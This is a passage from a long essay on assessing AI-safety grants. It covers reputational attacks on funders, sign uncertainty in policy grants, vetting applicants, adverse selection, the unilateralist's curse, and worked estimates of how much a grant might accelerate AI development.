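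Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* made the dispute public in December. Tarbell answered that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. The complaint, as reported, was about who had paid the reporter, and OpenAI had an interest in discrediting unwelcome coverage. But readers can't check whether the firewall holds. Donors to a programme like this could ask for every article to carry a line naming the fellowship and its main donors, so that no company can present the connection as a discovery.

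The criticism widened in September, when Crozier (2026), in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused allies of Anthropic of backing organizations that warn about AI. That month, US officials also attacked effective altruism as a whole. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

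Forlini describes these attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws. So far it doesn't seem to have worked on the public, whose opposition to AI appears to have grown. Officials were probably harder to win over from the start. The administration also opposed regulation because it feared falling behind China and hurting the stock market, so it might have rejected the same proposals from a group with a spotless reputation.

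The cases therefore show plenty of criticism but very little lost influence. They may understate the harm, because an official who stops returning calls leaves no record. Still, a reviewer who expects a project to ruin the field's standing is predicting more damage than any of these episodes clearly caused.

### Why it is hard to know whether a policy helps

Policy grants can achieve a great deal. In 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on the security of its nuclear weapons. The work led to a report whose authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. The senators then wrote a law that had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written when Joe Biden was president-elect, opens with this example.

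Grantees usually pursue an intermediate goal, such as a new law, in the hope that it will lead to a safer world. Open Philanthropy admitted that for many such goals in AI, it didn't know whether success would be good or bad in the long run. It called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that the effect could be positive or negative. Nunn and Lugar faced much less of this uncertainty, because they could be fairly sure that fewer unguarded warheads would make the world safer.

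One of its examples was tighter regulation in the US and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Another was faster AI development, which might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources or might leave too little time to prepare. The table applies the same reasoning to one policy, a US law requiring companies to have a licence to train the largest models.

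| What the assessor believes | Likely effect of the licence on risk |
|---|---|
| US companies are years ahead of everyone else | Lower, because the leaders have to test more and nobody overtakes them |
| Less careful foreign developers are a few months behind | Higher, because those developers may take the lead |
| Other countries would copy the law | Lower, because careless developers have fewer places to go |
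| Officials would grant licences to anyone with good lawyers | Slightly higher, because the public would trust unsafe models more |

In 2015 Altman held the first view. He doubted that a little regulation would cancel out US companies' huge head start. The Trump administration's fear of China is closer to the second. Mallaby's reviewer suspects that people use China as an excuse for a race they want anyway, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the US and China are today have agreed on nuclear treaties. An applicant should say which of these beliefs the plan depends on, and what the team would do if that belief proved wrong halfway through the grant.

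Open Philanthropy also shows how much a chance of harm reduces a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now add a 20 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm:

expected benefit = 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth only half as much. If the funding bar were $30,000 per unit, the grant would have to produce at least 33.3 units, so the funder could accept at most a 6.7 percent chance of that harm.

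Open Philanthropy responded by favouring research into which goals are worth pursuing, training, better advice for governments, and work on a few goals it had come to trust, such as finding ways to become highly confident that an advanced AI system works as intended. This is sensible for a funder that doesn't know what to campaign for, but it partly postpones the problem. The people it trains will eventually have to support or oppose particular laws, and the funder will have no say in which ones they choose.

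### Five checks on a proposal

An assessor can compare proposals by their audience, messenger, tone and reversibility, and by who else would get the blame. Here are two invented projects that make the same argument about AI risk:

| | Private briefings for 12 legislators | Online film for 2 million viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who can act on the advice | Mostly voters, with some investors and founders |
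| Messenger | A retired defence official | A famous actor |
| Tone | Dry, with the doubts included | Vivid, with the worst case on screen |
| Reversibility | Twelve phone calls can correct a mistake | Copies stay online after a correction |
| Who else gets the blame | Other experts who advise the same offices | Anyone who warns about AI |

The applicant should describe the most dangerous person likely to pay attention to the work and what that person would learn from it. Investors may respond to a frightening film much as they do to a striking evaluation result. It also helps to ask whether the audience would feel deceived if it found out who was paying the messenger.

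Bostrom points out that a vivid description can set off mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not. This vividness makes a film persuasive, but viewers may remember the worst case and forget that it was presented as unlikely.

Some policies are also harder to undo than others. A law that expires after three years limits the damage if it turns out to do more harm than good, whereas a new agency may last for decades. To find out who else would get the blame if the work went badly, the assessor can ask two organizations that work with the same audience. They may know that an office's staff are tired of AI briefings, or that a single mistake would end a negotiation.

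The briefings look safer on all five checks, but that doesn't settle which project to fund. Legislators may ignore experts until voters care about the subject, and Horizon's critics objected to influence that the public couldn't see. The film has the advantage of being public. The funder might support it if the applicant agreed to remove one misleading scene.

### When caution silences a needed warning

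Checks like these tend to favour bland projects, because people blame a grantmaker for an embarrassing grant but almost nobody notices a warning that was never published. Bostrom calls the result a "signaling hazard". When a topic attracts cranks, able researchers and their sponsors may protect their reputations by avoiding it or by adding needless mathematics and expensive equipment, and important questions go unstudied.

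AI safety was once such a topic. Legg told TIME that many people he spoke to found the idea of AGI "completely bonkers". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, dismissed his forecast until 2023. In 2010, a funder that cared mainly about looking respectable would have refused most of the people who took the problem seriously.

Some campaigners think funders are still making this mistake. A comment under *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites Holly Elmore, a supporter of pausing AI development, who writes that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence. If she is right, their caution didn't protect them from the attacks of 2026. Nobody can tell whether bolder campaigns would have provoked worse attacks or won more allies.

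A funder should judge harm to its own reputation separately from harm to the field. EA Funds, for example, had to consider the risk to its host organization. That kind of risk is a legitimate reason to pass a project to another funder, but it doesn't show that the project does more harm than good. An assessor should reject a project on reputational grounds only after identifying who would be put off and which decision they would make differently. False claims and hidden sponsors are reasons to reject a project even if nobody has complained. Annoying a minister with an accurate warning is a reason to reject it only if the project needs that minister's help.

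## Checking the applicant and asking other funders

The same plan can be safe with one team and dangerous with another. A researcher who finds a way to strip the safeguards from a popular model might warn the developer before publishing the method, or might post it online immediately. Assessors can rarely tell from the proposal which is more likely, so they also have to learn about the applicants from experts, previous funders, referees and sometimes rumours.

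The best public material on these checks comes from Linch Zhang, who writes online as Linch. He assessed applications part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds has since closed. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes nine cases, most of them applications he saw the fund refuse. ("Longtermist" funders care mainly about humanity's long-run future.) He changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants, so outsiders can't check his accounts. Many of the projects later got money from other funders or private donors.

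### Experts, past grants and references

One academic proposed an approach to preventing human extinction that looked new and promising, in a field that nobody at the fund knew. Linch asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the idea was a common line of work there. Linch treats this as a problem of character rather than competence, because the applicant had misdescribed the research.

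Another academic applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline rarely represented in the field. This time the expert was an acquaintance whom colleagues could vouch for. The expert found the applicant's published work lacking in rigour but didn't know the applicant's subfield. An opinion like this is much weaker evidence, and a funder that relies on it will tend to reject applicants from unfamiliar disciplines.

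In the case most relevant to capabilities, an application came with a lot of buzzwords and a few endorsements from people in the community. After reading it carefully and discussing it, the assessors couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. The endorsements didn't help, because someone can honestly vouch for a researcher's talent and good intentions without having considered who would use the results. But the assessors hadn't shown that the project would do harm either. Before refusing, a funder in this position could ask a question that a good applicant can answer in a paragraph: what result would a safety team want that a capabilities team would ignore?

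The fund also turned down some previous grantees. One had delivered no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. Others had produced mediocre work, which Linch thinks may be the most common reason on his list. Neither is a sign of danger, but an earlier grant is often the only chance to see how someone behaves once they have the money. Funders screening for harm should therefore also check whether the team published anything it had promised to hold back, and how it reacted when someone found a mistake.

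Assessors rely heavily on references because they have so little time. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes having well over 100 applications to assess and about $1 million depending on his own decisions. He read most applications once. For those he examined closely, he usually spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and rarely much more. He felt most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as an accomplishment he could verify or a person he trusted vouching for the project. He admits that this favours insiders.

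Applicants also learn what assessors look for. Mowshowitz wrote after an earlier round that the process rewarded a clear story with links to credible people and no obvious downside risks. In 2024 he saw many applications written that way. One remedy is to ask each referee to name somebody who has disagreed with the applicant, and to call that person too.

Nobody can do all this for every application. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), also by Linch, argues that most borderline projects are only a little above or below the funding bar, so investigating them further gains very little. He would investigate further only when a project might do either a lot of good or a lot of harm and the extra work is likely to settle the question.

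*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) compares the gain from checking applicants with the gain from finding strong projects. Finding a $1 million project worth ten times the bar gains $9 million, while stopping a $1 million project worth half the bar saves $500,000, so the find is worth 18 times as much. However, this assumes that a bad project only wastes money. If it would also do $10 million of damage, stopping it is worth more than the find, and the essay recommends care where the downside could be large.

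### Investigating a rumour

A colleague once warned Linch of rumours about an applicant whose project sounded promising. He looked into them himself and found enough red flags about the person's integrity or character to turn down the application. His examples of such red flags are credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to people at work.

In another case, he had a few smaller worries about an applicant's history and had started to look into them when he learned that a different grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and is reasonably sure that none of his worries came true. He calls this a good example of how too much caution can have downsides or even do net harm.

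His caution may still have been reasonable, even though this applicant turned out fine. If worries like his are justified one time in ten, nine in ten such applicants will turn out fine. He only found out because someone else took the risk. A funder can't learn how often it is wrong about the people it refuses unless it looks them up later.

An applicant's integrity matters more for risky projects because the funder can't watch what the grantee does with a dangerous result. *LARPing as a grantmaker* warns against any plan that amounts to "empower this sketchy person and hope they do good things". It is hard to decide who is sketchy without punishing applicants for gossip about them.

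Suppose three people tell an assessor that an applicant lied to a former employer. If two of them heard it from the third, the assessor has only one report. The assessor should first find out who saw what, and drop any claim that nobody can trace to a witness or a document. The assessor should then tell the applicant the allegation and ask for a reply. If that would expose a source to retaliation, the assessor may have to decide without a reply, but should treat the finding as weaker and record why.

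It also helps to decide beforehand which findings would matter. A faked dataset is strong evidence about whether someone will report a dangerous result honestly, whereas a messy break-up with a co-founder may be irrelevant.

### What another funder's refusal means

Some donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would approve them and thought they could pay faster than the fund. The manager looked into these grants. According to Linch, the fund had already refused several of the projects, and the manager doubted that some of the others would meet its standards.

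These donors had run into adverse selection. Projects that informed funders like tend to get money early, so those still looking for it are worse than average. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. If every bidder makes an honest guess at the value of an oil field, the highest guess wins and is probably too high. A funder who makes a grant that nobody else wanted to make is in the same position as the winning bidder.

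The effect can grow quickly. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects are harmful, and each funder independently pays for 60 percent of the harmless projects and 10 percent of the harmful ones.

| Funders that have considered the projects | Harmless projects still unfunded | Harmful projects still unfunded | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 36% |
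| 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 86% |

A donor who meets one of the leftover projects after five refusals should be very worried, even if the proposal looks excellent.

But the table assumes that harmless projects usually get funded, and most real refusals have little to do with harm. Linch chose his cases partly because they involve downside risks, but he says funders mainly refuse projects because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. In 2022 he wrote that most serious applications fail because of the person or the person's fit with the project, which is compatible with this explanation because the wrong person makes good results less likely. If each funder in the example also funded only 10 percent of the harmless projects, the harmful share would stay at 10 percent however many funders refused.

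The reason for a refusal therefore matters far more than the number of refusals. If a fund refused because it ran out of money, an assessor learns nothing about the applicant from that refusal. A new project asking for $20,000 may never have reached an informed funder. Linch warns against assuming that every unfunded project has a hidden flaw, because funding in this field is far from efficient. An assessor should ask the other funder whether it examined the project and whether harm was among its reasons for refusing.

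### The unilateralist's curse

When adverse selection misleads a single donor, the whole group faces the unilateralist's curse, since one mistaken funder is enough for a harmful project to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

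Nobody in this story has to be selfish or even biased, because some honest guesses will always be too high. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, and their errors are independent, then

chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A harmful project is more likely to be funded when the applicant applies to more funders, even if no funder becomes less careful. If each funder independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving the project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) with five funders and 79 percent with fifteen.

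But funders' errors are rarely independent, because funders read the same forums, consult the same experts and sometimes copy one another. The next table keeps each funder's error rate at 10 percent but assumes that all the funders share a single judgement on some fraction of projects.

| Number of funders | Always independent | Common judgement half the time | Always a common judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
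| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 15 | 79% | 45% | 10% |

When funders' decisions are correlated, the group behaves more like a single funder. Fewer harmful projects get funded, but a good project that one funder wrongly refuses is also less likely to be funded by another. If each funder has a 40 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good project, five independent funders will all refuse it only 1 percent of the time, while five that always agree will do so 40 percent of the time. Linch argues for having many independent funders for the same reason, because they are less likely to overlook an unusual but great project.

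Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to counter the curse. First, people can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, they can correct for the curse privately, by acting only if an idea still looks good after allowing for the likely overestimate. In one version of the model, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best cutoff for the estimated value is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of 0. Third, they can defer to the group, for example by going ahead only if they think a majority of those able to act would vote in favour.

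"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" acknowledges that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Its reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even where other pressures already make people too timid. A funder still has to judge whether the curse or timidity is the worse problem in its own field.

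Funders can also defer to each other too much. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If five funders follow the rule "never pay for what another has refused", and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good project, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 41 percent.

### How one enthusiast can carry a project

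The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately gives enthusiastic individual recommenders a lot of power, so an applicant mainly needs one recommender who strongly favors it. Recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender may direct. Mowshowitz explains that the software then takes the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 from each to the applicant they now value most, until the money runs out.

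Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* confirms that the process generally favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". That suits hits-based giving, because averaging twelve recommenders' opinions tends to favour projects that nobody minds. But if one recommender loves a project and the other eleven think it is dangerous, it still gets that recommender's money, just as it would if the eleven had found it dull.

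The others can still try to persuade the champion during the discussions, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. Recommenders can also publicly disown a recommendation, which warns other donors but doesn't stop the payment. In 2025 at least two did so for Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000, and one did so for Zig Zag Technology ($30,000). The announcement gives no reasons, so the objections may not have been about harm.

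SFF also uses a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates, so a project that most people rate poorly gets less from it. In 2025 it accounted for about a tenth of the money recommended ($3.6 million of $34.3 million). The panel of outside organizations that SFF added in 2026 may catch more of the harmful projects, though it has no veto.

A stricter rule would require a second supporter. If twelve recommenders each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly supporting a harmful project, at least one would do so 72 percent of the time, but at least two only 34 percent of the time. The real figures should be lower, because recommenders talk to one another. But the rule would reduce funding just as much for a brilliant, unusual project that each recommender has only a 10 percent chance of appreciating. SFF could limit this loss by requiring a second supporter only when several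 recommenders say that a project would do harm.

### Should funders tell each other about refusals?

Sharing reasons for refusals would help with adverse selection and the unilateralist's curse, but Linch doesn't think funders should usually publish them. The reasons may include private information, writing them up takes time, and a well-known fund can do a lot of damage by criticising an individual in public. Publishing them might also deter good applicants and lead other funders to copy a highly subjective judgement.

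In a comment under his post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers had no private channel for asking one another about applicants. Linch replied that he and others were working on one. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been exchanging information semi-systematically for about a year, but data protection made this hard for most applications.

Checking also took time and effort. Austin Chen of Manifund, who thinks the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, considered such checks worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. Manifund had consulted other funders on two of its first 20 or so grants. Asking more people delays the applicant's answer, because the funder has to wait for the slowest reply. Funders that decide in rounds can reduce the work by sending one list of names.

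The strongest objection came from a commenter who noticed that most reasons against publishing a judgement also apply to sharing it through private channels. If a judgement is too subjective to publish, other funders shouldn't rely on it in private either, because the applicant can't answer it there. The commenter thought funders should expose faked data publicly, but in most other cases drop the matter and let the next funder decide for itself. Another person was uncomfortable with funders telling one another things they weren't willing to tell the applicant.

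Linch answered with a list of what he would and wouldn't pass on:

| Pass on | Keep back |
|---|---|
| That the applicant received an earlier grant, unless the funder promised secrecy | That the proposal fell below the first funder's bar |
| A judgement of earlier work that the second funder can't see | A judgement of public work that the second funder can assess |
| An outside expert's view, if the second funder doesn't know the field | Anything the applicant said in confidence, such as a family tragedy that delayed a project |
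| Findings about character if the source agrees, or otherwise only the conclusion | |

Most of this is sensible, but sharing only a conclusion about someone's character is risky. The second funder can't test it, and the applicant may never learn of it. If the second funder then refuses, a third may hear of two refusals and believe that two people independently found something wrong. But silence could also do the most harm in these cases, because the next funder may have no other way to find out.

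A funder that passes on such a conclusion should at least say how strong the evidence is and whether the applicant has had a chance to reply. The funder that receives it should treat it as a reason to investigate, not as a finding, and record where it came from so that nobody counts it twice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund may show an application to other interested funders, but says it won't share its evaluations more widely without the applicant's permission. A funder can also ask applicants who has refused the project and why, though they often don't know the reason because rejected applicants seldom get detailed feedback. Linch once wrote an elaborate explanation for an applicant, but colleagues persuaded him not to send it, and he thinks they were probably right. Funders could still explain refusals based on possible harm, since these are uncommon and an applicant who knows the reason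 can correct a mistake or change the plan.

### New money and new funders

All of this will get harder if many more people start giving. Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) estimates that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. The lower figure uses the companies' valuations at the time and assumes donors aim to spend 10 percent of that wealth each year. The higher one assumes valuations double and donors aim for 15 percent. Ransohoff warns actual spending could be much lower than these targets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion a year if both companies go public, according to The Next Web.

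Only a fraction would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a jump in that funding from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion at first. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting figure for 2025 ($0.22 billion) is only about half of what Manifund says Coefficient Giving alone gave that year. But it seems plausible that there would be more money than projects ready for it, which would tempt donors to fund projects that others had refused.

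The number of donors matters as well as the amount of money. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* expects thousands of new multi-millionaires who want to give but don't yet know how, and says most of the advice they get will be to think bigger, move fast and back people who can execute. If 100 of them considered a harmful project and each had a 2 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 87 percent.

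New donors can also decide very quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2026 campaign for farm animal charities, supporters used up one donor's $250,000 matching offer in less than two days, and the organisers began holding informal dinners at AI companies. That speed does little harm when the charities are well known, but it is riskier when a donor hears about a new AI project over dinner, because the donor and the funders who have already examined it may not know about each other.

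A new donor can avoid most of the danger with a few emails. Before giving more than, say, $50,000 to a project that could do harm, the donor could ask the applicant which other funders have considered it, then ask two of them whether harm was among their reasons. A week is usually long enough to get an answer. Established funders could help by publishing one address for such questions and promising to reply. Donors should still make up their own minds, because if every new donor follows the same two advisers, the field gains a lot of money but little independent judgement.

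## Weighing hidden harms against visible benefits

After these checks, the assessor knows roughly what could go wrong and how far to trust the applicant. The assessor then compares the possible harm with the expected benefit, which is much easier to see.

A successful research grant produces a paper with named authors and a public citation count. A fellowship can list its alumni and their employers. But if the same paper helps a company finish its next model a day sooner, nobody records it. Thousands of people contributed to the model, the engineers who borrowed the idea probably won't mention it, and even the company may not know how much the paper helped. Lost goodwill is just as hard to trace to the project that caused it.

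Even specialists with inside access find acceleration hard to measure. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A funder could not find out afterwards whether a $300,000 grant brought a model forward by a few hours.

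### What refusals cost

Refusing a good project also does hidden harm. If a funder turns down a team that would have found a serious flaw in a popular model, nobody notices that its paper is missing. Critics may bring up an embarrassing grant for years, but they rarely blame anyone for a refusal.

People mostly discover that a rejection was wrong when someone else funds the project. That is how Linch learned that his worries about one applicant had been groundless. In the comments under Linch's post, Austin Chen of Manifund says that Manifold, a prediction market he worked on, "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied to a grant programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The start-up investor Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas turned it down, but Alexander funded it. Chen isn't a neutral judge of Manifold's value, but nobody can name the good projects that every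 funder refused.

These two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different projects, and the same funder can easily have both. Funders are too generous to respectable technical teams because they see papers that look good but not the acceleration the work causes. Fear of blame also makes them too hard on eccentric or controversial applicants, who may be less dangerous than they look.

A refusal can also be right even if the feared harm would never have happened. A project might have a 90 percent chance of doing good worth 1 and a 10 percent chance of doing ten times as much harm. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the funder should refuse it, even though nine in ten such refusals will turn away a project that would have done good. If the harm were only five times as large as the good, the expected value would be +0.4, and refusing such projects would be a mistake.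 To judge its screen, a funder therefore has to know both how often the feared harms would occur and how large they are compared with the benefits.

### Two sets of 100 projects

Chen compared AI safety grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where an investor can happily fund 99 failures if the hundredth company is Facebook. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, but a grant can do much more damage. For example, a funder might back someone whose outreach is combative and unconvincing, or someone with poor judgement about information hazards.

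Chen agreed that this risk was real but doubted that it deserved much weight. He used two hypothetical sets of 100 projects to show what the right weight depends on. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each, three do 1,000 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing.

Now add a screen that stops a share *d* of the harmful projects and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones. On average, the totals become

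first set = 1,000(1 − *f*) − 400(1 − *d*)

second set = 2,000(1 − *f*) − 3,000(1 − *d*)

The screen is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the good it loses. In the first set, this means 400*d* must be greater than 1,000*f*.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Total without a screen | +600 | −1,000 |
| The screen helps if | *d* is more than 2.5 times *f* | *d* is more than two-thirds of *f* |
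| Total if *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3 | 700 − 200 = +500 | 1,400 − 1,500 = −100 |

The same mediocre screen loses 100 units in the first set and gains 900 in the second. A funder that doesn't know which set its applicants resemble should use the screen if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that they resemble the second. But even with the screen, funding the second set does slightly more harm than good, so a funder with applicants like these would do better to fund nothing until it has a better screen or different applicants.

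Chen's intuition that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm favours the first set. He also thinks that, in the first set, funding everything beats trying to pick the ten best. A funder who picked ten and somehow avoided all the harmful projects would still need a 60 percent chance of including the one great project to match the total of +600. That is a lot to ask if, as Chen believes, the best projects often don't look very good at the start. (Picking ten would also cost only about a tenth as much, which his totals leave out.)

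A funder can't easily test this intuition against its own past grants, because much of the harm is hidden. Suppose it notices all the good its grants do but only a tenth of the harm. It would score the first set at 1,000 − 40 = 960 and the second at 2,000 − 300 = 1,700, so the second would look almost twice as successful even though it did more harm than good.

Chen and Kaufman may both be right about different kinds of project. If a fund receives 100 applications of each kind, funding them all gives −400. Screening both kinds gives +400, but screening only the second kind gives +500. For example, a funder might approve most studies of known mechanisms in small models with little review and look much more closely at outreach to investors or research on dangerous biology.

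### When to decide quickly

Zach Stein-Perlman gives new grantmakers similar advice in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*. In fields where funders have too few people to evaluate everything, Stein-Perlman recommends funding some projects after little investigation and worrying as much about losing a great project as about funding a poor one. The exception is a project that might do large damage beyond wasting the money. The advice is based on the arithmetic from the last section, in which finding an excellent project gains 18 times as much as a correct decision on a borderline one. Stein-Perlman warns that many of these observations come from reasoning in advance rather than from experience.

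The exception can matter a lot. Suppose ten teams each ask for $1 million, and each project has a 20 percent chance of doing $10 million worth of good and otherwise does nothing. An assessor who funds all ten after a quick look gains $10 million on average, because the projects do $20 million worth of good and cost $10 million. A second assessor investigates thoroughly and has time for only three. Even if those investigations always correctly predict whether a project will succeed, the second assessor gains 3 × 0.2 × $9 million = $5.4 million on average.

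If each project has a 5 percent chance of doing $30 million of damage, funding all ten loses $5 million on average, while the careful assessor still gains $5.4 million. With these numbers, careful assessment is better when a harmful project would do more than about $9.2 million of damage.

As a third option, the assessor could check all ten projects briefly, only for harm. If that check stops 80 percent of the harmful projects and 10 percent of the others, the gain is about $6.4 million, more than with either of the other approaches. The assessor can therefore judge merit quickly and still check every project for harm. Most projects will need no more than a half-hour call to a technical expert, which costs very little compared with $1 million.

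### How much could one grant speed up AI?

Acceleration is usually the hardest harm to estimate for technical grants. Suppose a team applies for a grant to build a tool that traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training documents that caused it. Developers could use the same tool to find and remove useless documents, and so train models more cheaply.

This side effect is realistic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, and suggests that most of it may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Its author's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If software improves *g*-fold a year, an idea that makes computing power go *k* times as far is worth

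days of progress = 365 × ln *k* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the tool makes computing power go 2 percent further, *k* is 1.02, and at tenfold progress the idea is worth 3.1 days. This is a slight overestimate, because companies also add computing power each year, and each day of total progress is therefore larger than the formula assumes.

The grant won't bring dangerous AI forward by the full 3.1 days, since companies may ignore the tool or someone else may soon find a similar improvement. If dangerous capabilities arrive only after that, the early start will have made little difference to the date. The full estimate uses these inputs:

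| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much further computing power goes | 2% | Assumption |
| Yearly software progress | Tenfold | Epoch AI's best guess |
| Chance that the leading companies use the tool this way | 10% | Assumption |
| Chance that dangerous capabilities arrive before others would have found the improvement | 10% | Assumption |

Multiplying gives 3.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.031 days. The grant would bring dangerous capabilities forward by an average of 45 minutes.

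In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If the effect is proportional to the delay, delaying that training run by half a day would postpone dangerous capabilities by about 45 minutes. A reviewer who estimates that a small grant would shift dangerous capabilities by a whole day is claiming that it matters as much as a 17-day pretraining delay at a leading company, and should recheck the inputs.

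If a $300,000 grant speeds up AI, it almost certainly does so through something that companies can copy or someone they can hire, because the money itself is tiny compared with what they already spend. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, about $49 million a day, $300,000 would have covered less than nine minutes of spending.

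Hiring needs a different calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose that a training programme sends six extra people into capabilities research at a company whose research labour is equivalent to 2,000 people. That raises the company's research labour by 0.3 percent. If its computing power stays the same, its progress speeds up by about 0.17 percent, which adds 0.6 days of progress over a year. The effect on the whole field would be smaller, since this is only one company. AI systems also count as labour in the model, so each human researcher adds proportionally less as a company automates its work.

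### Which assumptions decide the answer

To compare 45 minutes of acceleration with a safety benefit, the reviewer has to put a dollar value on time. The first five funders in the table near the start expect to give about $1.3 billion in 2026, or $3.5 million a day. If bringing dangerous capabilities forward by a day loses the world a day of the work this money funds, the 45 minutes cost $110,000. If the tool would also do as much for safety as $600,000 spent on projects that just meet the funding bar, the net benefit is $190,000 after subtracting the $300,000 grant and the cost of acceleration.

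The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Acceleration | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | +$190,000 |
| Software improves twofold a year | 2.5 hours | −$65,000 |
| Software improves fiftyfold a year | 27 minutes | +$235,000 |
| The tool makes computing power go 20% further | 6.9 hours | −$712,000 |
| 50% chance that dangerous capabilities arrive before others find the improvement | 3.8 hours | −$249,000 |
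| A lost day costs $35 million | 45 minutes | −$799,000 |
| A lost day costs nothing | 45 minutes | +$300,000 |
| The safety benefit is worth $300,000 | 45 minutes | −$110,000 |
| The safety benefit is worth $3 million | 45 minutes | +$2,590,000 |

With the original benefit and the original price per day of acceleration, the grant breaks even if it speeds up capabilities by about two hours. Nobody could detect an effect that small afterwards, so the decision depends on judgements the funder makes before paying.

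The size of the safety benefit matters at least as much as anything about acceleration. Any harmful side effect would make a project that barely meets the funding bar not worth funding, but an excellent project can still be worth funding if it causes several hours of acceleration. On these assumptions, a $3 million safety benefit would still outweigh 18 hours of acceleration, and a reviewer who spends all the available time on the harm may miss this. *LARPing as a grantmaker* similarly argues that the best opportunities are many times better than the mediocre ones.

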